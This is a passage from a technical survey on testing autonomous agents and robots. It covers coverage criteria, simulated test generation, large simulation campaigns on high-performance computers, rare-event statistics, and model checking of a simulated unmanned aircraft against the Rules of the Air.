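The all-paths criterion may be too strict. Winikoff (2017), in *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, repeated the analysis with the all-edges criterion, also called branch coverage. The tests must take every branch of the program at least once, but not every combination of branches. For example, each action must succeed in some test and fail in some test. Covering the four trees this way takes between 141 and 10,777 tests, which is feasible, and failure handling makes little difference to the number. The number of plans per goal matters more than the size of the program. The tree with 776 actions and two plans per goal needs a quarter as many tests as the one with 363 actions and three plans per goal.

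Agent programs still tend to need more tests than conventional ones, as they do in three of Winikoff's four comparisons. A conventional program with 62 statements and a realistic number of exception handlers needs at most 122 tests, compared with 141 for the agent program.

Tests that cover every edge can still miss wrong priorities among plans. For example, the indoor robot might wrongly rank following the path above stopping for obstacles. One test in which the battery is low and a path appears a few turns later, and another with only an obstacle, would together take every branch without exposing the mistake. Winikoff calls covering all edges a minimal requirement and notes the argument that covering all paths suits systems whose history matters. For the smallest tree, covering all edges takes 141 tests, while covering all paths takes 25 trillion.

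Agents built on language models are a different kind of program, but their developers often don't do even the minimum testing. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) reports that existing tests fully covered only 14 of 98 branch conditions that control how such agents are orchestrated. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) generated tests from the declared structure of ten agent workflows. Their tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted uses of a tool and 36 of 48 possible delegations from one agent to another.

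### Agents that play the surroundings

Testers can use a coverage criterion to decide when to stop, but it doesn't help them find inputs that reach the difficult branches. Finding these inputs is especially hard for a robot that works with people, because the inputs must form a plausible sequence of human behaviour. In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software*, Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder (2016) compared three ways of generating such sequences. Their main example was BERT2, a robot that hands over the four legs of a table one at a time. The person asks for a leg and, when the robot holds it out, says they are ready. The robot must not let go unless its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand near it and is pulling on it.

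The code under test was 264 lines of ordinary Python, not a BDI program. It ran in a simulator, where the tests controlled the behaviour of a simulated person. All three methods first produce an abstract test, a sequence of events such as asking for a leg and then looking at it. A second step chooses details such as the angle of the head at random within permitted ranges.

The simplest method is to generate random sequences of events. It needs no model, and if events occur as often as in real use, failure-free runs can support a statistical claim about reliability. But a random sequence rarely completes the whole procedure for four legs.

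The next method uses a model checker. Araiza-Illan and colleagues modelled the robot, the person and the sensors as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They wrote each situation they wanted to test as a property, for example that a robot reaches a certain place within a minute, and the model checker UPPAAL searched for a run that satisfies it. AJPF instead searches for a run that violates a property. The team then removed the robot's own steps from the run, which left a script for the person and the sensors. They wrote 91 such properties by hand for the handover task.

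In the last method, BDI agents model the person, the sensors and the robot. A "verification agent" gives the others beliefs, for instance that the person will ask for three legs or will get bored. The agents use these beliefs to choose plans, and a record of the plans they carry out becomes the abstract test. The simulated person therefore acts for reasons, and one event leads to the next, as in a real handover.

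Choosing the beliefs is difficult because there are 38 of them, which gives 2^38 possible sets, about 275 billion. A companion paper, *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016), compares choosing sets by hand, at random and by reinforcement learning. The learning program tried one set after another and received a reward when more of the agents' plans ran. Its choices settled after about three hours. All three approaches produced some tests with the highest code coverage achieved, but random choice missed some branches and choosing by hand took much more human work.

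### Pass, fail and not checked

A test also needs a rule for judging what happened, because an agent's own report of success is not enough. Winikoff and Cranefield describe a traffic controller that achieves its goal by turning every light at a junction green, which is dangerous. An agent can also fail to achieve its goal and still behave correctly, as when it doesn't route cars across the only useful bridge because an accident has blocked it.

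Araiza-Illan and colleagues wrote each requirement in temporal logic and turned it into an assertion monitor, a small state machine that ran alongside the robot's code and checked for violations. Engineers can also use such monitors on a robot in service, which is called runtime verification. In testing, a monitor's verdict can be passed, failed or not checked. For example, if the person never asks for a leg, the test doesn't check when the robot lets go, so counting it as a pass would overstate the evidence.

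The next table shows how often the robot broke each of four requirements, out of the tests that checked that requirement. Each method had 160 tests, and no test found a violation of the robot's other two requirements.

| Requirement | Random | Model checker | BDI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide within the time limit | 4 of 23 | 50 of 87 | 16 of 61 |
| Release the leg if the person is ready | 0 of 3 | 10 of 45 | 5 of 36 |
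| Keep the leg if the person is not ready | 0 of 24 | 0 of 97 | 2 of 65 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 31 of 64 | 2 of 130 | 4 of 83 |

Only three of the 160 random tests checked whether the robot releases a leg to a person who is ready. The random tests also missed three of the 14 groups of human and robot behaviour the team wanted to see, while the other two methods covered all 14. Many of the tests from BDI agents ran 92 per cent of the robot's code, the most that any of them ran.

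Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that BDI agents were the most effective at finding violations, because only their tests revealed the robot breaking the rule about keeping the leg. The evidence for this is thin, as it consists of two tests. The team also attributes the violations of the first three requirements in the table to the robot sometimes failing to decide in time, a fault the other methods had already exposed. Random tests found the most obviously dangerous of the four violations, the robot closing its hand too near the person, far more often than either of the other two methods.

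The case for BDI agents is stronger on effort. Building the agents took about six hours, compared with ten and a half for the automata, and generating each test with the agents took five seconds. UPPAAL took between 0.001 and 33 seconds, and the tester could not predict how long. The team also did not have to write properties in temporal logic when using the agents, although someone still had to select the beliefs or set up the learning.

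BDI agents had less of an advantage in a second example. A home-care robot fetched food, cleared the table and checked the fridge and the taps in a flat with a small dog. Tests from the agents again covered the most code, 86 per cent, but all three methods found violations of every requirement. A random list of requests is a reasonable test in this case, because the person does not have to follow a long procedure. If the robot hit the dog, it also fell over and could not finish that task or any later one, which hid much of its other behaviour.

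### When a finite test suite is complete

None of these methods shows that the tests are sufficient, but for some programs a tester can prove that they are. A test suite is complete if every correct program passes all of its tests and every faulty program fails at least one. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) proposes using complete suites for individual software modules and letting agents coordinate the tests of the whole system.

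Eder and colleagues use the controller of a driverless freight train as their example. It receives the train's position and speed, a limit up to which the train may travel, and a warning if there is an obstacle. It can only tell the train to accelerate, coast or brake. Position and speed can take infinitely many values, but the controller only compares them with thresholds. Inputs that produce the same comparison results form one class, and the controller treats them alike. Eder and colleagues found 28 classes. In one of them, for example, the track is clear, the destination is far away, the position is reliable and the train is going too fast.

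Grouping the inputs into classes reduces the controller to a state machine with six states. A standard algorithm, the H-method, generates about 600 tests for it, none longer than four steps. Two steps are enough to reach any state, a third tries an input there, and a fourth checks that the controller has moved to the right state. In one test, the train first stands still with no permission to move, and the controller must leave the acceleration at zero. The train then receives permission to travel ten kilometres, and the controller must accelerate.

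Passing all 600 tests proves that the controller's logic matches the model, provided that two assumptions hold:

- The program has no more states than the tester has allowed for, in this case six. If the code contained a hidden counter and ignored every tenth obstacle, no four-step test would reveal it.
- The program uses the same conditions as the model. If the speed limit were 22 metres per second but the code compared the speed with 23, a test at 30 would pass and nobody would try 22.5.

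Eder and colleagues would check both assumptions by static analysis, which examines the source code without running it. In black-box testing, by contrast, the tester has to guess how many extra states a program might have, and the number of tests grows exponentially with that guess. Because the model may omit a requirement, Eder and colleagues add a second set of tests derived from the requirements.

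The module tests are poorly suited to testing a train. In one, the train appears to be almost at its destination just after setting off, then far away again, and the test ends while it is accelerating. Such a jump is useful for checking how the software handles a bad position reading, but not for checking whether a train can complete a journey. System tests must therefore follow whole journeys and obey the laws of motion. Eder and colleagues would generate them from a tree of scenarios, which experts must help to build because the controller's model does not specify which sequences are realistic.

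Agents would run most of these tests in simulation on cloud computers and the rest on a real train. Some agents would simulate the physical surroundings. Others would connect to the train's hardware, where they could corrupt position readings or have obstacles placed on the track and removed. A coordinating agent would record which transitions between the controller's states the tests had covered, and assign new journeys to reach the missing ones. The agents would work out each step during the test, because generating perhaps millions of tests in advance would take too long.

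The coordinator's test target on the real train is to cover every transition in normal operation. This is edge coverage again, but its weakness matters less here because the module tests have already established that the logic is correct. The tests on the train mainly have to show that the software works with its hardware. Aviation standards require some tests on the real equipment anyway, and the target gives a reason to stop at a particular number of tests.

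Eder and colleagues had not yet evaluated the proposal when they published it, and their example, a controller with six states, is an easy one. They also exclude neural networks, systems too complex to model comprehensively, and multi-agent systems that may change their plans or create new ones while running.

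## Large test campaigns on high-performance computers

One simulated flight does not depend on the result of another, so each can run on its own processor at the same time. High-performance computers have thousands of processors and a scheduler that distributes the work among them, which makes very large test campaigns practical. The quality of the results still depends on the choice of runs and the quality of the simulator.

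### From parameters to reruns

A campaign begins with a scenario and a list of what may vary in it. Suppose an unmanned aircraft has to avoid another aircraft. The engineers vary the range of its sensor from 0 to 10 kilometres in steps of 10 metres (1,001 values), and the other aircraft's heading in steps of 10 degrees (36 values) and speed (10 values). A parameter sweep, which tries every combination, takes 1,001 × 36 × 10 = 360,360 runs. If each run takes one minute, a single processor would need 250 days and a thousand would need about six hours.

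Simulating the flight takes most of that minute. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes a test environment that ran an in-service control algorithm 320 times a second on one processor core. At that rate, 360,360 cases take 19 minutes. If a program has only a few million relevant inputs, testers can try them all.

A sweep shows where behaviour changes, such as the shortest sensor range at which the aircraft still turns away in time. A model checker can also sweep a sensor's range. Each new parameter multiplies the number of runs, so adding ten wind strengths would increase the running time from six hours to sixty. A sweep can also miss failures that occur between the values it tests. If the agent fails only when the other aircraft's heading is between 183 and 187 degrees, steps of 10 degrees will miss the failure.

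The alternative to a sweep is to draw the parameters of each run at random. If the values come up as often as they do in real traffic, the share of runs that fail estimates the probability of failure. A sweep does not provide this estimate because it tries rare conditions as often as common ones.

The scheduler sends the runs to free processors. Each run has its own copy of the simulator and the agent, its own parameters and its own seed, the number a program uses to generate its random values. If every processor used the same parameters and seed, the campaign would repeat one run thousands of times. Engineers record the seeds because repeating a failed run with the same seed should reproduce the failure.

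Engineers store a trace of each test run. For a rational agent, the trace should include its beliefs and selected plan at each turn of the reasoning cycle, so that engineers can distinguish a bad decision from a sound decision based on a false belief. After a repair, they rerun the failed tests first and then the whole campaign, since the repair may have introduced new faults.

### Two campaigns for driverless vehicles

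*Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (Samak, Samak and colleagues, 2024) describes a small campaign of this kind, in which an off-road vehicle had to brake for animals on a dirt road. The team tested four object detectors (neural networks that pick out objects in camera images) in eight kinds of weather at four times of day, for a total of 128 runs. They packed the simulator and the driving software into containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. A control server gave each simulation its weather and time of day and collected its records afterwards. The team ran 16 simulations at a time, eight on each of two graphics processors.

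The vehicle passed 58 of the 128 runs. Sorting the failures by parameter pointed to one cause, the poor performance of the two smaller detectors at midnight and 6 a.m. With these detectors, the vehicle failed all 32 runs at those times. They detected the animal poorly or not at all, and the brakes almost never triggered.

The campaign took 79 minutes. Samak and colleagues estimate that the same runs would have taken 10.66 hours in sequence. They call this a sevenfold saving, although the ratio is closer to eight. Their estimate implies five minutes per run, so eight batches should have taken only 40 minutes. The other 39 minutes presumably went to starting and stopping batches, or to simulations slowed by sharing a processor.

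*Digital Twins in the Cloud* (Samak, Samak and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that followed, used Clemson University's computing cluster. In the simulated scenario, a car drives through a city centre and must brake for a broken-down vehicle in its lane. The user gives the framework the driving software, the simulator and a file listing the parameters. The framework then queues the runs, starts the simulators, stores the records and can stream live video of every run. The team used it with two schedulers to show that it does not depend on either.

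The tests combined four detectors, eight times of day and eight kinds of weather, for a total of 256 runs in eight batches of 32. The car avoided a collision in 210 of them. It did so in all 128 runs with the two full-size detectors, but in only 55 of 64 runs with one of the smaller versions and 27 of 64 with the other.

One batch of 32 runs finished within three minutes. At three minutes each, the runs would take 1.6 hours in sequence, so Samak and colleagues give a theoretical speed-up of 32 times. They expect more than 25 times in practice, because runs have to wait for resources, and their abstract says about 30. The team calculated all three figures without timing the runs in sequence. Peak use averaged 143 processor cores per batch, or between four and five per simulation. A thousand such simulations at once would need about 4,500 cores, so an estimate that assumes one processor per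 run can be too optimistic.

The sweep includes heavy snow as often as clear weather, so the pass rate of 82 per cent is not the probability that the car stops in time. Neither study is evidence about BDI agents, because simple rules decided when to brake, based on what a neural network had detected. Samak and colleagues designed the framework to accept other driving software, which could include a BDI agent, but they did not try one.

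### When identical runs differ

Rerunning a failed test is useful only if the simulator produces the same result each time. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, tested this with CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. They ran six road-junction scenarios 1,000 times each, keeping the time step and the planned path of every car and pedestrian the same. Positions deviated from their average by up to 59 centimetres, enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

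Chance and colleagues considered a deviation of up to one centimetre acceptable. CARLA met this limit in all six scenarios only while the computer was at most about 75 per cent busy and no vehicle had hit anything. On a busy machine, the operating system may run the simulator's parallel tasks in a different order each time. Engineers therefore need to fix the time step, the pathfinding maps and the scheduling as well as the seeds, and to stop each run at the first collision. The limit on load conflicts with a campaign's aim of keeping the processors busy.

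Such differences can be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than ten centimetres. At that rate, a check of 100 runs has about a 74 per cent chance of missing all such cases.

A test is flaky if it can pass on one run and fail on the next with nothing changed. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially flaky. A failure that disappears on the second run may therefore still be real. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each scenario in two simulators and trusting the results more when the simulators agree.

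### Searching for rare failures

Random sampling wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability p to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 100/p runs, so if a failure occurs once in 10,000 flights, estimating its probability takes about a million simulated flights.

A search can reduce the number of runs needed by choosing dangerous conditions more often, but it must then correct the resulting bias. Suppose a strong crosswind occurs on one flight in 1,000, and the aircraft collides on a tenth of those flights and on no others. The true probability of a collision is one in 10,000. If engineers simulate the crosswind in half of 10,000 runs, they will see about 500 collisions, an apparent rate of 5 per cent.

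To correct this, they give each collision a weight, which is the real probability of its conditions divided by the probability used in the campaign. Here the weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The 500 collisions then count as one, and one in 10,000 is the right answer. This technique is importance sampling, and in general the estimate is:

```
estimate of p  =  (1/N) × sum, over the runs that failed, of  P(x) / Q(x)

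P(x) = probability of conditions x in real use
Q(x) = probability of conditions x in the campaign
```

In this example, about 1,900 runs are as accurate as a million unweighted ones.

The method works badly if the search neglects some kinds of failure. Suppose the aircraft has a second fault that causes a collision on one in 5,000 flights without a crosswind, and the engineers simulate the crosswind in 999 runs out of 1,000. Only about ten of their 10,000 runs have no crosswind, so they will almost certainly miss the second fault and report a third of the true rate. If they do see it, that one collision's weight of 999 raises the estimate to about one in ten. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

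Engineers seldom know in advance which conditions are dangerous, so the search has to find them. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) did this for a car on a simulated motorway. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. After each round, the program shifted its sampling towards the conditions of the most dangerous runs, typically the worst 1 to 20 per cent. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain random sampling.

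The weights depend on how often each condition occurs in real use. O'Kelly and colleagues obtained these probabilities by training models of human drivers on videos of real motorway traffic. They acknowledge that the final figure is meaningful only if such a model of normal traffic can be estimated from data. The videos could not show how people behave around driverless cars.

Adaptive stress testing aims to find the most likely ways a system can fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes its use on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. The search program chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers. It looked for near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and received a higher reward for more probable sequences of events. Such a search gives engineers realistic failures to study,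 but it does not estimate how often they occur, and failures may still exist if it finds none.

Even good estimators have been tested mostly on failures that are common by aviation standards. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate results for probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000. In aviation, the limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours.

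### What a clean record proves

Sometimes a campaign produces no failures at all. This does not show that the probability of failure is zero, but it does limit how large the probability can plausibly be. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05
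        p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)
          ≈ −ln(0.05) / N
          ≈ 3 / N
```

If p were any larger, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. The same calculation applies to hours of operation if the failure rate is constant. Ladkin (2015) gives the corresponding figure for 99 per cent confidence as 4.6/N in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*.

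The next table applies the 95 per cent bound to the four limits for manned aircraft. The last column assumes 10,000 processors that each simulate flight at ten times real time, for a total of 100,000 simulated flight hours per hour.

| Failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One processor at real speed | 10,000 processors at ten times real speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 2 minutes |
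| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 hours |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 12.5 days |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3.4 years |

The disputed classification of a collision avoidance failure as catastrophic or only major therefore determines whether the tests need 3.4 years of computing or three hours. Real flights could not practically supply the three billion hours required for the catastrophic case either. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put worldwide jet traffic at a little over 75 million flight hours a year, so the entire fleet would need about 40 years to fly that many.

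A program that only just meets the limit, with a true rate of one failure in a billion hours, has a 5 per cent chance of completing the three-billion-hour test without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, its failure rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit. Littlewood and Wright point out that after a failure, engineers must find and remove the fault and then decide how long the next test should be. If they start again from zero, they need another 3.4 years.

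Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that such testing was impractical. Their target was ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and they calculated that testing 10,000 copies in real time would take 114 years. They accepted that testing faster than real time could help with systems that seldom receive an input. But they saw little room to speed up a flight control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second and usually has little spare capacity. Someone or something must also judge every output, which can take longer than producing it.

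Computing power is less of an obstacle now. A million processors running at ten times real speed would complete the three billion hours in 12.5 days. Testers can also skip uneventful flying if a function acts only on demand. Suppose an aircraft meets another on a collision course once in 10,000 hours. A limit of one failure in a billion hours then allows one failure in 100,000 encounters, and 300,000 failure-free encounters would support that claim. If each encounter takes one minute, a thousand processors could run them all in five hours. However, the result would depend on the assumed encounter rate and would not cover an agent that makes a dangerous turn when no other aircraft is near.

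### Conditions for the 3/N bound

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and if the tests detect every failure that occurs. Meeting these conditions is harder than getting enough computing time.

Test results are independent if, once we know the probability of failure, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the next. Separate simulations with different seeds can meet this condition, but a BDI agent in service keeps its beliefs and goals from one encounter to the next. An agent that has flown for six hours may hold an outdated belief that a newly started agent does not. Ladkin notes that the statistics suit software that returns to a known state after each use. For other software, testers must treat everything from start to shutdown as a single input. A test campaign for an agent should therefore simulate whole flights, or start each encounter with beliefs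 and goals that agents really have at that point in a flight.

Realistic sampling means that inputs occur as often in the campaign as in service. Ladkin requires the two distributions to be identical and gives an example of how a small difference can matter. In some critical software, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode in which the normal function does not work. If that combination never appears in the test data but occasionally occurs in the new application, a long failure-free record will not predict the resulting failures. A parameter sweep does not reproduce the distribution of inputs in service, so 360,360 successful runs in the aircraft example would not justify a bound of 3/360,360. The formula also does not apply directly to a search that favours dangerous conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes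 a separate estimator with guarantees for a finite number of weighted runs.

Fidelity matters because all the runs use the same simulator. If its sensor model never fails to detect an aircraft against the sun, even three billion hours of runs will not include such a failure. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. A simulator built from the developer's description would have left out that dependency.

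### The link to the Hartree Centre

The Liverpool group planned a test campaign for a simulated aircraft controlled by a BDI agent. The simulated aircraft belonged to the Virtual Engineering Centre, a University of Liverpool initiative whose partners included Daresbury Laboratory and BAE Systems. Cameron and colleagues intended to add sensor models of varying complexity and run the collision-avoidance scenario many times on Daresbury's high-performance computers. They wrote that "potentially billions of scenarios" might need investigation. At one minute each, a billion scenarios would take 10,000 processors 69 days. They described the method and the available computers but reported no results from these runs.

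The Virtual Engineering Centre's *Developing evidence for certification*, a short case study of the work with BAE Systems, describes the link to the computers through a partnership with the Hartree Centre at Daresbury. It says that companies can put software models of their aircraft or components into the centre's framework, and that connecting the model to the computers means supporting evidence for certification "can be generated". The case study describes this capability but gives no number of runs, computing time, failures found or estimated failure rate, and it does not state that anyone ran the agent on the Hartree Centre's machines.

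The Hartree Centre's more recent *Reducing aircraft system certification timescales with AI* (2025) has a similar theme, but it describes using AI to help produce hazard assessments, the documents in which safety engineers list and classify what could go wrong with an aircraft system. It does not report a simulation campaign.

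## Model checking and flight simulation of one unmanned aircraft

The Liverpool group reported no large simulation campaign, but it closely studied its simulated aircraft, registered VEC123 after the Virtual Engineering Centre. In 2011, Webster and colleagues checked an early version of the aircraft's agent against three Rules of the Air. In 2012, they added distances to the environment model so that they could check how close two aircraft came. *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014) extends the work to 23 properties and describes an error that model checking found after simulated flights had missed it. Dennis and Fisher's textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, has since given the certification of unmanned aircraft its own chapter.

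### The Executive and its subsystems

The Executive, a Gwendolen agent, replaces VEC123's pilot. It divides a mission into eleven flight phases, such as waiting at the ramp (where aircraft park), taxiing, cruising and landing. One phase, "emergency avoid", interrupts the cruise when another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close. The Executive decides when to change phase, and the flight control system carries out its decisions.

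Seven subsystems supply the Executive with information:

| Subsystem | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Air traffic control link | Clearances and instructions |
| Detect-and-avoid sensor | Nearby aircraft that pose a hazard |
| Environment | Bad weather, closed airspace, changes at airports |
| Fuel | Fuel level |
| Navigation | The aircraft's position |
| Planner | Routes, including routes around an intruder |
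| Vehicle | The condition of the aircraft and its flight phase |

The Executive polls the subsystems, checking each in turn for anything to report. Without polling, the subsystems could send so many messages that the Executive had no time to act on them. Polling also reduces the number of states AJPF has to explore. But a report about an intruder has to wait until the Executive next polls the sensor.

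For simulated flights, the Executive ran as a separate program and exchanged messages with the simulator over a network. Cameron and colleagues built the simulator from three existing products, connected by a central hub. FLIGHTLAB, an engineering tool for flight dynamics, calculated the motion of a light aircraft. X-Plane, a flight simulator with a map of Britain's terrain, supplied the height of the ground, which the aircraft needs to take off and land. A modified version of London Control, an air traffic control game, added other traffic based on recorded flights. The hub could also connect the university's other flight simulators, so human pilots could fly near VEC123.

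The test mission ran from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland, mostly along air corridors. The team put an intruder in VEC123's path, flying towards it at the same altitude. When the two aircraft were 20,000 feet (about six kilometres) apart, the Executive selected emergency avoid and VEC123 turned right. It returned to its route once the intruder had passed. Cameron and colleagues intended the aircraft to stay 1,000 feet apart, and they describe both distances as arbitrary.

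### Twenty-three properties

The team took its requirements from the Rules of the Air, interviews with experts on airmanship, and debugging. Airmanship here includes routine good practice that is not explicit in the Rules, such as checking fuel before take-off.

| Origin | Properties | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Air | 7 | Avoid other aircraft (3); obtain clearance before moving on the ground or taking off (1); respect the 500-foot and 1,000-foot rules (2); do not set off for an airport in bad weather without radio contact (1) |
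| Airmanship | 14 | Keep polling each subsystem (7); pursue the mission until it is complete, then stop (2); know the fuel level before taxiing, cruising and landing (3); divert when airspace closes (2) |
| Rules of the Air, with distances | 1 | Stay at least 500 feet from the intruder |
| Debugging | 1 | Delete old beliefs about fuel |

The rule on clearance is one of the easiest to translate into logic. An aircraft may not taxi without permission, so the team wrote:

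```
□(B taxying → B taxiClearanceGiven)
```

The formula means that whenever the Executive believes the aircraft is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance to taxi. Two similar formulas cover lining up on the runway and taking off. The proof assumes that the flight control system executes commands correctly, so that a command to taxi never results in a take-off.

A diversion takes several steps. Suppose an official information service reports a smoke cloud that affects all airspace within five nautical miles of some point, up to 10,000 feet. The simpler of the two diversion properties requires only that the Executive eventually believes it has ordered a diversion. The stronger one, with the details of the messages left out, is:

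```
□(B closure → ◇(A request_route ∧ ◇(B route ∧ ◇A enact_route)))
```

This means that whenever the Executive believes airspace has closed, it must eventually request a new route from the Planner, then receive one, and then order the aircraft to follow it.

Other formulas are weaker than the requirements they represent. The experts said that a commander must pay attention to air traffic control. The corresponding formula, □◇B polled(atc), means that the Executive never stops polling the air traffic control link. An Executive that polled the link only once an hour, or ignored every answer, would still satisfy the formula. This kind of temporal logic does not measure elapsed time, and the team notes that a phrase like "as soon as it is possible", which appears in the Rules, has no obvious translation into its operators. They suggest real-time model checkers such as UPPAAL as a possible remedy.

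The weather formula is stricter than the rule it represents. The rule forbids an aircraft without radio contact from setting off for certain airports when the forecast there is bad. The formula requires an Executive waiting at the ramp under these conditions to stay there forever. An agent that waited for the weather to clear and then left, as the rule allows, would fail the check.

One of the airmanship properties requires that once the Executive believes its mission is complete, it eventually stops trying to complete it. This is so obvious that nobody would write it down for a human pilot, but a program needs the instruction. The formula assumes that the Executive has only one mission per run.

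Seven rules are a small part of the Rules of the Air, but many more can be written in the same logic. In 2012 Liu, a Liverpool master's student, translated sixty of the rules into temporal logic but did not use them to verify an aircraft.

### One formula for three collision rules

The first three properties on the team's list come from different rules. *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* require aircraft that approach head-on to turn right if there is a danger of collision. Under *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* (2007), a commander must also take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control. Finally, nobody may fly so close to another aircraft that this creates a danger of collision. The team gave all three rules the same formula:

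```
□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))
```

The formula is that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder, it eventually believes it has changed to the emergency avoid phase. The team justifies this formula with assumptions about the rest of the aircraft. It assumes the Planner will choose a route that turns right, so the formula need not mention the direction. Changing phase is the only thing the Executive can do to avoid a collision, so it counts as taking all possible measures. The team also assumes that the sensor will detect every intruder and that the Planner will never choose a route that brings the aircraft too close to another.

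The most obvious loss in the 2014 formula is the direction of the turn. The 2011 version of the head-on rule, □(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)), requires a right turn. To test it, Webster and colleagues planted an error in the agent. The agent should have put avoiding a collision ahead of correcting its course, but the faulty version did both. Near an airport it began to turn right, away from the intruder, and then turned left to get back on course. AJPF found the error, which the 2014 formula would have missed because the faulty agent still started its emergency manoeuvre.

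The 2014 design leaves the choice of direction to the Planner, which AJPF did not check. This may be sensible engineering, but showing that the aircraft obeys the head-on rule now requires separate evidence about the Planner. The direction still matters legally because the CAA's *SERA.3210 Right-of-way* also requires both aircraft to turn right.

Leaving out the direction of the turn does allow for airmanship. In 2011 the team also wrote an agent that turned left if the other aircraft seemed about to turn left, since turning right would then make a collision more likely. They had to replace the head-on property with three, covering intruders that intended to turn right, intended to turn left, or had unknown intentions. This agent would satisfy the 2014 formula as written, but so would an agent that turned left for no reason.

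The formula also sets no deadline, so an Executive that changed phase after a collision would satisfy it. Because the formula applies only once the Executive believes there is an intruder, proving it cannot show that the aircraft avoids creating the danger.

The 2014 list also has no property for a conflict between rules. One of the three rules in the 2011 study requires aircraft near an airport to make all turns to the left unless told otherwise. The team chose that rule partly because it can conflict with the head-on rule, but it is not among the 23 properties in the 2014 list.

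### Putting distances into the model

The 500-foot rule is a low-flying rule that forbids flying "closer than 500 feet to any person, vessel, vehicle or structure". The rules on keeping aircraft apart give no distance, so the team assumed 500 feet was also the minimum safe distance between two aircraft.

The first formula for this rule resembles the collision formula: if the sensor warns that the aircraft may come within 500 feet of something while it is flying, the Executive eventually selects emergency avoid. AJPF can check this without position data, because the usual environment model represents an intruder only as a message from the sensor. But the formula does not establish how close the aircraft actually get to each other.

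To check the distance, the team wrote a simple model of the airspace in Java. Each aircraft had a latitude, longitude, heading and speed, and both stayed at the same altitude. The team recorded the avoidance manoeuvre in the flight simulator and noted VEC123's heading before the manoeuvre, after the right turn and after the turn back to the left, and the time between the turns. They gave the modelled aircraft the same turns. The model added the belief separationUnsafe to the Executive exactly when the distance was less than 500 feet, so the belief was always correct, which it might not be on a real aircraft. The property to check was therefore □¬B separationUnsafe.

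The team also reduced the Executive to the core plans it needs to detect and avoid an intruder, so the result applies to a smaller program than the one that flew the whole mission. It does not rule out the possibility that the omitted plans, which deal with matters such as fuel and clearances, could delay or interrupt the manoeuvre.

With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model had only one possible run. The team concedes that checking one run looks like testing, but argues that AJPF offers more because it checks every state against a formal property and reports how any error arose. An assertion monitor attached to an ordinary simulation could do much the same.

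The team then varied the sensor range from 5,096 to 6,096 metres (about 16,700 to 20,000 feet), using one line of Java that made AJPF branch over every whole number of metres. The property held for all 1,001 ranges. This parameter sweep inside a model checker is exhaustive for those values but covers only one kind of encounter.

The sweep also stopped well before the rule was likely to fail. In 2012, Webster and colleagues reported a minimum separation of 1,129 feet at the longest sensor range, 20,000 feet, and 944 feet at the shortest, 16,700 feet. Both separations are about 5.6 per cent of the range. Geometrically, this proportion should stay fixed if VEC123 turns instantly through the same angle each time and neither aircraft changes speed. The separation would then fall to 500 feet at a range of about 8,900 feet. The team had chosen 16,700 feet only because it is about 1,000 metres less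 than 20,000 feet. Continuing the sweep to shorter ranges could have let a sensor manufacturer learn how much range the aircraft needs.

### A gap of 309 feet

The team compared the checked model with the flight simulator by running the same encounter in both. The sensor range was 20,000 feet.

| Model | Minimum separation | Difference from simulator |
|---|---|---|
| First checked model | 1,129 feet | 309 feet more |
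| Checked model with turn rate | 929 feet | 109 feet more |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | |

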